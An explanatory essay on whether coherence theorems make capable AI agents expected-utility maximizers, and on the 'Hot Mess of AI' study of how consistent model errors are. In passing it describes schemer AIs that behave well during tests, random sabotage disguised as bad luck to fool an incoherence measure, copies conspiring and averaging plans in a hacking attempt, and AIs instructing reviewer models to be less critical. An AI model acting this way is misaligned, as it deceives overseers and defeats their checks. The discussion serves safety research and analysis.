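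## Whether coherence theorems turn capable agents into maximizers

The agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days on work that didn't improve their scores. People who think capable AI will be coherent expect less of this waste as systems improve. Their most formal argument relies on the coherence theorems, which are mathematical results about preferences.

### The theorem and its four axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the most famous of these results in the 1940s. It concerns an agent that chooses between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery with one entry. The theorem has four conditions, or axioms:

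- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes the train at least as much as the bus, and the bus at least as much as walking, it likes the train at least as much as walking.
- Continuity: no outcome is so good or so bad that its probability stops mattering. Suppose an agent prefers a holiday to a cup of tea, and tea to a broken leg. It must then prefer the holiday to the tea even with some tiny risk of the broken leg, and prefer the tea if the risk is high enough.
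- Independence: adding the same extra possibility to two lotteries doesn't change which one the agent prefers. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* gives the example of a coin toss between a trip to Freedonia and a trip to Sylvania. Anyone who would like some spending money in Freedonia should prefer the same coin toss with that money added.

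An agent's preferences obey all four axioms if and only if some utility function exists such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

The numbers in the utility function come from the agent's attitude to gambles. Suppose the best outcome, a cake, has a utility of 1, and the worst, no food, has a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between a biscuit for certain and a 60% chance of the cake, the biscuit has a utility of 0.6. A coin toss for the cake has an expected utility of 0.5, so the agent prefers the biscuit. Doubling all the numbers would leave every choice the same. The agent doesn't have to calculate anything, because the numbers are only a compact description of its choices.

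The theorem gives no reason for an agent to obey the axioms. For that, its users turn to money pumps.

### Three cents poorer

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay one cent to swap any item for one it prefers. It starts with A. It pays a cent to swap A for C, a second cent to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It now has A again and is three cents poorer, although it preferred what it received in every trade. A trader could repeat this until the agent ran out of money. In Omohundro's version, which Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats, a person with circular preferences among three Californian cities wastes money on taxis.

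Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) gives the example of an agent that pays to trade pizza slices with different toppings until it is back to the slice it started with. He calls this a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy was better by the agent's own standards and worse in no respect. The agent could have kept its original slice and its money.

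A subtler pump punishes agents that violate independence. It uses the Allais paradox, a famous experiment on how people choose between gambles, which Yudkowsky presents in a slightly adapted form:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 90% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |
| Second choice | 50% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 45% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

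Most people pick A in the first choice and B in the second, but no utility function can produce both answers. Suppose getting nothing has utility 0, $1 million has utility 1, and $5 million has utility v. Picking A first means 1 is greater than 0.9v, so v is less than about 1.11. Picking B second means 0.45v is greater than 0.5, so v is more than about 1.11.

The second choice is the same as the first, except that a coin toss decides whether the agent gets to play. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that starts at A. If the coin lands heads, the agent gets nothing, and if it lands tails, it gets whichever option the switch shows. Before the toss, the agent faces the second choice, so it pays a cent to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, it faces the first choice, so it pays another cent to move the switch back. Heads costs it one cent and tails costs it two, so either way it would have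 done better to leave the switch at A.

Yudkowsky concludes from such cases that if we can't see an AI defeating itself, we can treat it as at least approximately maximizing expected utility. He compares the various theorems to spotlights that all shine on one structure. He acknowledges that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but he thinks people couldn't spot the remaining mistakes of a machine much more intelligent than they are, so it would look coherent to them. He also says that his own demonstrations are intuitive arguments and not real proofs.

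His best example is a hospital administrator who has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. Suppose the administrator spends $1 million on a transplant that saves one child, and turns down ten dialysis machines that would each cost $100,000 and save three people. Moving the money would save thirty people instead of one. If the administrator never misses an opportunity like this, his decisions will roughly fit a single price per life, even if he finds the idea of such a price repugnant and has never had one in mind.

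The argument assumes that an administrator wants to save lives, and shows only how his decisions must fit together if he does.

### Any behaviour maximizes something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, centred his 2018 objection on this gap. As Ronny Fernandez summarizes it in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, any behaviour maximizes some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximizing a utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed.

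The first premise sounds false but is easy to prove. Suppose a robot twitches at random for an hour. It gets the highest possible score under a utility function that assigns 1 to the complete history of that hour, including each twitch, and 0 to every other possible history. The same construction works for both AIs in the opening example that melted down a reactor. One utility function gives the top score to a long calculation, and another gives it to reading French poetry while that particular alarm rings on that particular evening.

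The same trick lets the agent that paid three cents to trade in a circle count as coherent, since it may have enjoyed the trading. In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Grace observes that an airline could claim to have money-pumped any passenger who flies out and comes home. The passenger doesn't mind, because they wanted the trip.

Fernandez accepts the logic but thinks Shah overlooked a connection. He argues that a system's behaviour will look goal-directed when it is useful to model the system as a maximizer. The twitching robot's utility function is just a list of its twitches, so nobody could use it to predict the next one. "It wants checkmate" is a short description of a chess program, and it helps predict the program's moves in new positions.

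Grace also rejects Shah's conclusion. One reason to agree with her is that behaviour can be consistent with a hypothesis and still be very unlikely if the hypothesis is true. A driver who goes round a roundabout nine times might be doing it for fun, but is much more likely to be lost. If utility functions that reward going in circles are rare, then learning that an agent is a maximizer should make us expect less circling. This argument depends on assumptions about which utility functions are common, which the theorem doesn't provide.

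A third reply is to rule out the strange utility functions from the start. John Wentworth's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) considers a simple world without chance and an agent that cares only about the state of that world at some final time. These assumptions rule out some behaviour. Suppose a delivery robot can always finish in either the garage or the yard. It goes to the garage when it starts from the loading bay, and to the yard when it starts from the street. If it cares only about where it ends up and isn't indifferent between the two places, no utility function fits both choices.

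In Wentworth's setting, calling an agent a maximizer is a substantive claim, but largely because the setting assumes that the agent cares only about results. An AI that refuses to lie whatever the consequences cares about its own actions too. Its behaviour might look incoherent to someone who recorded only how each day ended.

Shah agrees that the missing premise may well be true. In an exchange below a later essay, he wrote that nobody can argue for AI risk from coherence theorems alone, but that there are plausible separate arguments that AI will be goal-directed. Training that rewards results is an obvious basis for such an argument. Another page on the AI Impacts site, *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, notes that coherence arguments apply only to creatures whose own choices might thwart their preferences. A system without such preferences is under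 no pressure to become coherent, however intelligent it is.

### Agents that cannot compare

*There are no coherence theorems* (2023), by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, argues that none of the theorems people cite as coherence theorems proves that an agent must maximize expected utility or else risk pursuing a dominated strategy.

| Result | What it establishes | Why it falls short, according to Thornley |
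|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | Preferences obey the four axioms exactly when they fit some utility function | It has nothing to do with losses |
| Savage | Much the same, with the agent's probabilities worked out from its preferences | It has nothing to do with losses |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | They constrain beliefs, not preferences |
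| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions work like probabilities | It covers neither preferences nor losses |
| Complete class theorem | Policies that no other policy dominates are those that maximize expected utility for some set of probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

Shah objected that Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem was too narrow, and proved a small theorem in response. An agent names the price it would pay to move from any possible world to any other, and if no series of trades can drain its money, its preferences can't be circular. Thornley agreed that this was a theorem but replied that avoiding circular preferences requires much less than maximizing expected utility. By the end they agreed on the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake.

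The axiom that matters most here is completeness, which requires an agent with no preference between two options to be indifferent between them. Thornley argues that an agent can lack a preference without being indifferent, even though it has to do something when offered two options. Adding a small bonus to one option can reveal the difference. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gets an eleventh. But someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with a preferential gap violates completeness, so no utility function describes its preferences.

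Such an agent seems vulnerable to a money pump. It prefers the egg with a dollar (A+) to the egg alone (A), and has no preference between the album (B) and either of them. Suppose it starts with A+. A trader offers B in exchange, and since the agent doesn't prefer A+ to B, it may accept. The trader then offers A for B, and the agent may accept again. It now has the egg without the dollar, although it could have kept both.

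But the agent's preferences don't require it to make either trade. Thornley proposes that after turning down an option, the agent never choose anything worse than that option. It gave up A+ when it accepted the album, and A is worse than A+, so it refuses the second trade and keeps the album. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred A to the album.

The policy never forces a bad choice on an agent that knows which offers are coming and can predict its own choices. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z, and the policy forbids Y because Y is worse than X. This is a problem only if the agent prefers Y to Z. In that case Z is also worse than X, and the agent would not have turned down X, because it would have foreseen being left with two worse options.

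Thornley's proof therefore requires an agent with foresight as well as consistent strict preferences. The policy can fail when the agent is surprised. If the album burned and the agent could choose only the plain egg or nothing, the policy would forbid both, because both are worse than A+. Thornley says that we should then blame the loss on the agent's ignorance rather than its preferences. This is a fair defence of the preferences, but an AI in the real world would face surprises all the time.

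The policy also requires the agent to remember earlier offers. An AI agent that had lost its record of the first offer would accept the second, so an agent with preferential gaps can avoid money pumps only if it keeps such records.

### Whether the gaps last

In a 2019 post, John Wentworth defended agents with incomplete preferences. He described one that keeps whichever pizza it has, anchovy or mushroom, and never trades one for the other. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell retracted this defense and argued that incomplete preferences do lead to dominated strategies.

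Their argument treats the agent as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. Suppose there are two members, and the agent will be offered one of two trades with equal probability. The first trade gives one member 3 points and takes 1 point from the other, and the second does the reverse. If each member vetoes the trade that would lose them a point, neither gains anything. If they sign a contract beforehand to allow both trades, each can expect 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 point. With the contract, the committee begins to behave like a single agent that maximizes the sum of their points.

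According to a passage quoted in the comments on the post, Wentworth and Lorell had established that a system that avoids dominated choices would almost certainly lose the strong gaps in its preferences, but not which preferences it would end up with. If they are right, a muddled AI could bargain with itself until it became a maximizer, and no one could tell in advance what it would maximize. Agent-4's creation of the single-minded Agent-5 in *AI 2027* is similar.

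Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) responds with theorems about agents that keep their gaps and still avoid dominated strategies, and Petersen says that Wentworth and Lorell's claim is false. The dispute then moved to whether the gaps still make a difference to how the agent behaves. When Thornley's agent refuses to swap the album for the egg, it acts as if it prefers the album. Each such refusal fills in a gap in practice, and after enough of them the agent might behave exactly like one with complete preferences. This is called trammelling. A commenter on Petersen's post objected that his proposal makes all the trammelling happen at the start instead of preventing it.

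The committee argument is strongest when an agent faces many uncertain trades and its members can bargain. It is weaker for an agent whose conflicting wants never affect the same decision, because its members have no reason to make the contract. Kokotajlo's if-else company, which seeks profit until it sees a disaster nearby, is an example.

Philosophers who study human choice are also divided. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, point out that incomplete preferences are very common in ordinary life, and think decision theory should change to accommodate them. Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, develops a new theory of choice for people with incomplete preferences, but also asks whether the puzzle that prompted it shows that rationality requires complete preferences after all.

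Gaps in an agent's preferences cause more trouble when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose one box contains an egg if a coin lands heads and an album if it lands tails. Another contains an album and a dollar for heads, and an egg and a dollar for tails. Both boxes offer an even chance of an egg or an album, but the second always adds a dollar. Yet however the coin lands, the agent would be comparing an egg with an album, and it has no preference between those even when one comes with a dollar. It could therefore claim to have no reason to prefer the second box. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that it must prefer the second box anyway, because that box gives it the same chances of better things. Their rule leaves the gaps in place but gives the agent less freedom to choose arbitrarily when it is uncertain.

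### Keeping to a plan

Thornley notes that the most careful defence of the axioms, Johan Gustafsson's short book *Money-Pump Arguments*, appeared only in 2022, well after most of the AI safety writing that relied on them. Gustafsson claims to find compelling money pumps against agents that violate completeness, transitivity or independence, but not continuity. His pumps for the other axioms assume completeness, so an agent that can safely violate completeness escapes those too. He also aims to show what rationality requires, and predicting AI behaviour from that requires the further claim that AI systems will be rational in his sense.

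Critics have also attacked independence, the axiom behind the switch example. *On The Independence Axiom*, a post from March 2026, discusses the economist Peter Hammond's 1988 proof that an agent must obey independence if it always carries out its plans and ignores, at each step, anything that could have happened but didn't. The post favors dropping the second condition. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this approach resolute choice: the agent picks the best overall plan at the start and sticks to it. In the switch example, a resolute agent pays one cent for B, sees the coin land tails, and leaves the switch alone even though it would now rather have A. The pump fails because the agent has paid only one cent, for a gamble it wanted.

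Gustafsson devotes a chapter of his book to rejecting resolute choice, and the argument over independence continues. *The Sequential Dominance Argument* acknowledges that versions of independence strong enough for the theorem need notably stronger assumptions than the weakest version does. On the other side, Adam Elga and Gustafsson have extended money pumps to agents who treat unknown odds differently from known ones, for instance by avoiding bets whose odds they can't work out. A summary of their 2026 paper, *Money Pumps for Agents Who Are Ambiguity Averse or Ambiguity Seeking*, reports that such agents are vulnerable to money pumps under very general conditions.

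All of these pumps also need someone to operate them. The philosopher Adam Bales argues that an AI could avoid exploitation without maximizing expected utility. One way is never to meet a trader who knows its weak spot. The losses may also be small. If an AI that manages $10 million had circular preferences, and someone led it through the full cycle of trades once a day at a loss of three cents, it would lose $10.95 a year. Its owners and its training probably wouldn't correct that. An AI that made the same mistake with factories would attract attention much sooner, so we have more reason to expect coherence in large, frequent decisions than in all decisions.

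### What a storyteller can assume

A writer can reasonably assume that the hero won't defeat a very capable AI by exploiting it through a cycle of trades. If the AI cares about results and can compare any two of them, the writer can also give it stable trade-offs between the things it wants. Such an AI would be predictable to bargain with, like the American and Chinese AIs that agree to build a joint successor in *AI 2027*.

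Coherence alone does not make an agent ambitious. A utility function that gives its highest score to being switched off at noon satisfies all four axioms. So does one that levels off, which would change the plot of Branwen's Clippy story. In the story, HQU accepts a 0.001% chance of a trillion points over an ordinary night's 100. If its utility rose with its points up to 10,000 and then stopped, the gamble would be worth 0.001% of 10,000, or 0.1, and HQU would choose the ordinary night. The plot needs an AI that values the trillionth point as much as the first, which is a much stronger assumption than coherence.

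The theorem also doesn't guarantee patience, because it describes a single set of preferences that the agent may not keep. An AI could prefer staples to paperclips on Monday and paperclips to staples on Tuesday, and satisfy every axiom on both days. A trader could charge it a cent each morning to swap one for the other, which would give the AI a reason to settle on one preference if it noticed. But a writer who wants the AI to pursue a campaign for years still has to explain why it noticed and how it fixed the problem. Similarly, 300,000 copies of an AI could each be coherent and all want different things.

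A dangerous AI also doesn't have to be a maximizer. HAL has no fixed rate for trading honesty against secrecy, which is roughly a preferential gap, and still kills most of the crew. An agent that violates completeness or independence could avoid every money pump described here by remembering what it has turned down and carrying out its plans, which are also the abilities it would need most in a conspiracy.

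Thornley has proposed building agents with preferential gaps, in the hope of making AI safer by having them willingly shut down when somebody presses a button. Suppose the AI that wanted a long calculation had a gap between being replaced in the spring and running until the autumn. A somewhat longer calculation wouldn't settle that choice, just as an extra dollar doesn't settle the choice between the egg and the album. The AI would then have no reason to suppress the coolant alarm to avoid being replaced. The plan works only if the gap lasts. If trammelling gradually filled it in, the AI could start out willing to be replaced and later develop a preference between the two options.

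## Whether AI errors become more or less consistent as models improve

The coherence theorems show what conditions an agent's choices must meet to avoid certain losses, but not how a particular AI model behaves. Hägele and colleagues measured one part of that behaviour, run-to-run consistency, in *The Hot Mess of AI*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They did the work in the summer of 2025, and newer models have since overtaken all the ones they tested.

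### Bias and variance

A bathroom scale that always shows two kilos too much has a bias of two kilos. A scale that shows two kilos too much half the time and two kilos too little the other half has no bias, because its average is right, but it has a variance of 4, which is two squared. Bias is the part of the error that repeats in the same direction, and variance is the part that differs from one attempt to the next. Most real scales have some of each, and the average squared error is always the sum:

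Error = Bias² + Variance

Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 for a scale that always reads high by the same amount and 1 for an erratic scale that is right on average. Hägele and colleagues link bias to the classic villain, because an AI with a wrong goal should miss the intended result in the same direction every time, and they link variance to accidents. Error means distance from what the developers wanted, so an AI that flawlessly carried out its own secret plan would count as making a large and very consistent error.

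For a multiple-choice question, they treat an answer as a list of probabilities, one for each option. Suppose the right answer is A, and a model picks A on 60% of its attempts and B on the other 40%. Its average answer is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so its bias² is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.4)² = 0.32. Its single answers differ from that average by 0.32 when it picks A and by 0.72 when it picks B, so its variance is 0.6 × 0.32 + 0.4 × 0.72 = 0.48. The total error is 0.80, and error-incoherence is 0.48 / 0.80, or 60%. (Most of the paper's charts use a related measure based on logarithms, which shows the same patterns.)

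When a model only ever gives two answers to a question, one of them correct, its error-incoherence on that question equals its success rate, which is why the model was also right 60% of the time. The same holds for a test that a computer program either passes or fails. If the program passes with probability p, its bias² is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p), so variance makes up a fraction p of the total error. A model that never passes the test has an error-incoherence of 0, and one that passes nine times in ten has an error-incoherence of 0.9. Over many tests, error-incoherence is an average pass rate that gives more weight to the tests the model fails more often.

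### Longer reasoning, more scattered errors

The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models in several sizes. All of them can write out a long train of thought before answering.

Two of the tests were multiple-choice exams. GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and MMLU covers 57 subjects. Each model answered each question thirty times, three times with each of ten sets of worked examples. A model would therefore count as inconsistent if its answer changed with the examples or between attempts with the same examples. Thirty attempts seem to be enough, because when o3-mini answered every GPQA question a hundred times, the averages had settled by the thirtieth attempt.

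The coding test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs with programs that check each repair. The models attempted the whole set thirty times, with a limit of 250 messages and one hour per bug.

The safety questions covered topics such as whether a model would accept a change to its goals. On a question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every attempt. Hägele and colleagues chose this example because it was among the most variable. They also asked the safety questions without answer options and converted the written answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. These numbers usually varied more when the models reasoned for longer.

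On all of these tests, error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. The coding result is the most relevant to takeover stories because fixing a bug takes a series of steps. Suppose a quick repair always passes nine of its ten checks and always fails the tenth. Its error is 0.1, all of it bias. If a long repair passes each of its ten checks 80% of the time, its error is 0.2, and 80% of that is variance. The models' failures on long jobs were more like the second case. Success rates alone don't explain this, since the models generally failed more checks on long jobs, which would have lowered error-incoherence if every check had been equally hard.

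Harder tasks produce more mistakes, but the share of error due to variance doesn't have to rise, because mistakes can be consistent. Someone who wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will give the same wrong answer every time, and a hard exam could easily be full of questions that invite such mistakes. One LessWrong commenter thought the result trivial because they treated all mistakes as variance.

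Difficulty could still distort the comparison, because models reason for longer on hard questions. Hägele and colleagues therefore split each model's attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer half had much higher error-incoherence.

*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on LessWrong, offers a different explanation of that split. A short argument can make only one or two of the options look plausible, while a long argument might make a case for any of them. If so, long answers would vary more because of the questions, whichever model was answering. The critic accepts the correlation but thinks we can learn nothing about the models from it.

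Another result supports this doubt. Raising the models' reasoning budget, a setting that makes them think for longer, slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. But when models thought for longer without a change in that setting, the extra thinking was associated with much less consistent errors. Perhaps a model that has already gone wrong tends to keep thinking for longer.

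*Value Leakage* (2026) describes a similar problem in a study of how far models' own values bias their numerical estimates. In eight of nine questions, the longer Claude Opus 4.7, a newer model, reasoned, the less biased its estimate was. This may not mean that longer reasoning reduces bias, because the model's first estimate seems to have driven both. When that estimate fell on the side the model didn't like, it reasoned for longer and also ended up less biased. Changing the reasoning setting avoids this problem because the experimenter decides how long the model reasons. The rise in error-incoherence with longer spontaneous reasoning therefore helps predict which answers will be erratic, but it is weak evidence that long reasoning makes a model erratic.

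Hägele and colleagues suggest, without claiming to have found the mechanism, that small random errors pile up unless something corrects them. A walker in fog who strays a metre to the left or right at every step will typically be about ten metres off the path after 100 steps. If the walker also goes halfway back to the path before each step, the typical distance is just over a metre, however long the walk. The researchers looked for this kind of correction by counting how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" in its reasoning. The count made no clear difference on GPQA, but on MMLU more frequent "Waits" went with higher error-incoherence, perhaps because the model was second-guessing itself.

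A takeover would take many steps, so it matters a great deal whether capable AIs learn to recover from their errors. An AI that could recover would not need to act consistently at every step.

### Larger models

To see how error-incoherence changes with model size, Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long a version of Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) reasoned about them. As the models grew, bias fell at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much faster on easy questions than on the hardest. The larger models' remaining errors were therefore more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on hard ones. The researchers found a similar pattern on GPQA. Google's Gemma 3 models also became less consistent on the hardest MMLU questions as they grew, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not.

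RobertM, whose post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* is the best-known critique, thought the paper's summary gave too much weight to the exceptions. Across the four sizes of Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell as size increased on four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the fifth. He thought the upward trends for Qwen3 looked like noise. He first wrote that larger models were more consistent in almost every experiment, but corrected this after another user, David Johnston, pointed out that the results were mixed. On one task, for example, Anthropic's Opus 4 was less consistent than the smaller Sonnet 4.

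A co-author of the paper replied that two of the three settings showed a robust link between intelligence and error-incoherence. But one of those two is the 2023 survey, which recorded opinions, and the other is an artificial exercise with tiny networks. The only setting that tested real language models had mixed results. The co-author concluded more modestly that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors on a fixed task less scattered, which still counts against the expectation that consistency comes automatically with scale.

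The direction of the trend matters less than it seems to, however, because error-incoherence is a share. Compare two models:

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Model B | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 80% |

Model B scores as far less coherent than model A, even though its error is a quarter of model A's and it varies less from run to run. It gets this score only because bias fell by a larger proportion than variance between the two models. Model B would still be the better choice for running a reactor or carrying out a coup.

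RobertM illustrated the point with a model that has a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. More than 99.9% of its error is variance, and he asked why this should reassure him that the model won't coherently pursue goals contrary to his interests. The author thought this would be much better than the reverse, and argued that if such a model did pursue a goal that nobody had trained into it, the goal would tend to differ between copies and over time.

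That reply assumes that the errors are lapses in the model's goals, but the tests mostly measured mistakes in exam answers and computer code. A model could make such scattered mistakes while always pursuing the same goal, as the chess program does when it varies its openings.

RobertM said that a rock, like his broken model, is extremely coherent by this definition. Johnston fairly replied that such cases hardly matter because the paper was about very capable systems. But the definition is more awkward at the other end of the scale, where a model that passes a test 99 times in 100 scores 0.99 for incoherence.

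### Imitating an optimizer

The clearest result comes from an experiment with tiny networks. Hägele and colleagues trained networks with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to find the lowest point of a four-dimensional function that was much steeper in some directions than in others. A simple program generated 20,000 sample routes of 4,096 small steps each, and the networks learned to predict the next step from the current position. The researchers then placed each network at 4,096 starting points and let it take 2,048 steps from each.

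Errors became more incoherent as the networks took more steps, though the smallest networks eventually got stuck, which stopped their variance from growing. Larger networks did better overall, but increasing size reduced bias much more than variance. The researchers concluded that networks learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably.

If that were true of AI in general, it would be good news. An AI's understanding of what it was supposed to do would improve faster than its ability to pursue anything single-mindedly, so training would be unlikely to produce the coherent villain. Johnston thought the result was some evidence for this, and that RobertM hadn't engaged with it.

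RobertM objected that a small network misses the bottom of the valley because it can't find it, not because it has a different goal. The experiment's design supports him. Every sample route came from a program heading for the true lowest point, so the networks had no wrong goal to learn. The experiment shows how quickly a network learns a perfectly specified goal, but the worry about AI takeover is mostly about badly specified goals.

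The variance in this exercise also has a different source. The networks always chose the most likely next digit, so a network would have taken the same route each time it started from the same point. The variance must therefore come from the different starting points, which makes it closer to a measure of how well a skill carries over to new situations than of run-to-run consistency.

### Averaging many attempts

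If random slips cause most of a model's errors, averaging many of its answers should remove them. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As statistical theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias stayed the same.

Suppose a model has a bias² of 0.10 and a variance of 0.40 on some question, so its error-incoherence is 80%. Averaging four answers cuts the variance to 0.10 and error-incoherence to 50%. Averaging 32 answers cuts them to 0.0125 and 11%, so the same inconsistent model now looks consistent, with a moderate bias.

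The researchers note that averaging over several attempts is usually impractical for an AI that acts in the world, because it can't undo an action and try again. But it can average its plans before acting. If 32 copies each proposed the next move in a hacking attempt, they could discard the outliers before acting on any suggestion. An AI with a high error-incoherence score might then be capable of a long campaign if it had enough copies and they cooperated.

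Averaging the answers of a model's copies leaves the errors they share, and those may become more common as models improve. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) reports that when repeated answers from one model are wrong, they are often the same wrong answer, though the reasoning behind them may vary a good deal. Wrong answers matched more often in larger models and in those built for reasoning.

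That seems to contradict the hot mess theory, but the two studies measured different things. If the earlier model that answers A correctly 60% of the time always answers B when it is wrong, its error-incoherence is 60%. If its wrong answers are spread evenly over B, C and D, its bias² falls to about 0.21, its variance rises to about 0.59, and its error-incoherence is 73%. Concentrating wrong answers on one option therefore lowers error-incoherence at a given level of accuracy. But larger models are usually also more accurate, which tends to raise it, so a model's wrong answers could become more alike while its error-incoherence rose.

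For takeover stories, the concentration of errors may matter more than the score. It suggests that copies of a strong model are likely to go wrong together, which would help copies conspire and make it harder to use one copy to check another. To address this, *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* used different models to settle doubtful cases, without showing them the answers already proposed. This did better than the original model's full reasoning in 12 of 14 comparisons.

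### Schemers and badly specified goals

RobertM complained that the paper basically assumes away deceptive schemers, meaning AIs that behave well until they can safely do otherwise. The author replied that a schemer fits easily into the framework because it consistently achieves something its makers didn't want, so its errors would be mostly bias. That is right once the schemer acts. Before then, RobertM pointed out, it will look "incoherent" but friendly. If model B in the table were a schemer that did honest work during tests, it would make only honest mistakes and get the same 80% score as a harmless model with the same skills.

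A schemer might also have good reasons to be unpredictable. Another LessWrong commenter observed that random behaviour is often the best strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, for instance, a perfect player picks each move a third of the time. Agent-4 in *AI 2027* sabotages the research that might expose it. If a real AI spoiled one experiment in ten at random, so that the failures looked like bad luck, and the rest succeeded, its error-incoherence would be 0.9, and the measure would class deliberate sabotage as a hot mess.

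Hägele and colleagues point out an important limit of their own. They divide bias into two parts, the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what its training rewarded and what its developers really wanted. They believe that the second gap was negligible on their tasks, since an exam question has a right answer. Where developers have specified a goal badly, better training closes the first gap and leaves the second as it was. Made-up figures show what could happen as a model improved, if the parts simply add up:

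| Stage | Bias from imperfect training | Bias from a badly specified goal | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 36% |
| Middle | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 50% |
| Late | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 16% |

Error-incoherence rises at first, which would look like support for the hot mess theory. It then falls sharply, and nearly all the remaining error comes from the developers' original mistake. Someone who saw only the early and middle stages would have had no warning of this.

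Training may have taught current models some of their errors. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AIs that launch other AIs to review their work and sometimes give the reviewers instructions that make the reviews much less critical. The post's tentative explanation is that the models have learned a general tendency to downplay problems. If so, the errors all tend to make the work look better than it is, and repeated runs wouldn't cancel them out.

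This limit also brings Hägele and colleagues close to Christiano, who worries about models that chase high scores. They conclude that research on reward hacking and badly specified goals deserves more attention relative to research on restraining a perfect optimizer of a goal nobody chose. RobertM rejected even that conclusion because he thought it rested on the claim that smarter models are messier.

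Hägele and colleagues revised their paper after RobertM's post, changing the term "incoherence" and narrowing their claims. The abstract on the ICLR page still uses "incoherence" on its own and reports that models become more incoherent the longer they reason. A later version uses "error-incoherence" throughout and reports that models' failures become more incoherent. They also softened the accompanying blog post, changing a heading that scale doesn't imply "supercoherence" into a statement about errors and adding a warning that their method can't reveal much about open-ended or hidden goals. They kept the abstract's forecast that AIs will sometimes cause industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

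Johnston's defence of the forecast is better than the one in the paper. If an AI's general abilities carry over to new situations but its intended goal does not, it should fail competently and consistently, like the maze network that ran to the corner instead of the cheese. If its abilities carry over no better than its goal, its failures should be more haphazard. Scattered errors are therefore evidence against the first case, which is more dangerous. Johnston thought a well-calibrated summary of the paper would call its results "extremely weak evidence" that much more capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming. That seems about right, since the tests measured neither confusion about goals nor scheming.

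### Evidence since the paper

Nobody seems to have repeated the full experiment on models released in 2026, but several studies have looked at how AI agents vary between runs. The broadest, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), tested 15 models on two benchmarks. It found that two years of new models had brought only small gains in reliability, although accuracy had clearly improved.

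One of their twelve measures, outcome consistency, is (2p − 1)² for a task that an agent completes with probability p. It is highest when the agent always succeeds or always fails. For a single pass-or-fail task, it gives a very different picture from error-incoherence:

| Success rate | Error-incoherence | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.64 |
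| 99% | 0.99 | 0.96 |

An agent whose success rate on a task rose from 50% to 99% would become almost perfectly consistent, because its behaviour would hardly vary. It would also become almost perfectly error-incoherent, since its rare failures would almost all be exceptions to what it normally does. A takeover plan depends on the agent's behaviour as a whole, so outcome consistency is probably the better guide to whether an agent could carry one out.

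Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% can still have a high average. Error-incoherence has a similar problem, since it counts every error on a task toward one total.

Agents become less reliable on long tasks. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers 10 models and 23,392 attempts, the average success rate fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 52.1% on very long ones. The four models that did best on long tasks showed the largest increase in variance from short tasks to long ones. The six weakest showed little or no increase because they mostly failed the long tasks. Mistral Nemo, for example, succeeded on 53.5% of short tasks and 8.1% of very long ones.

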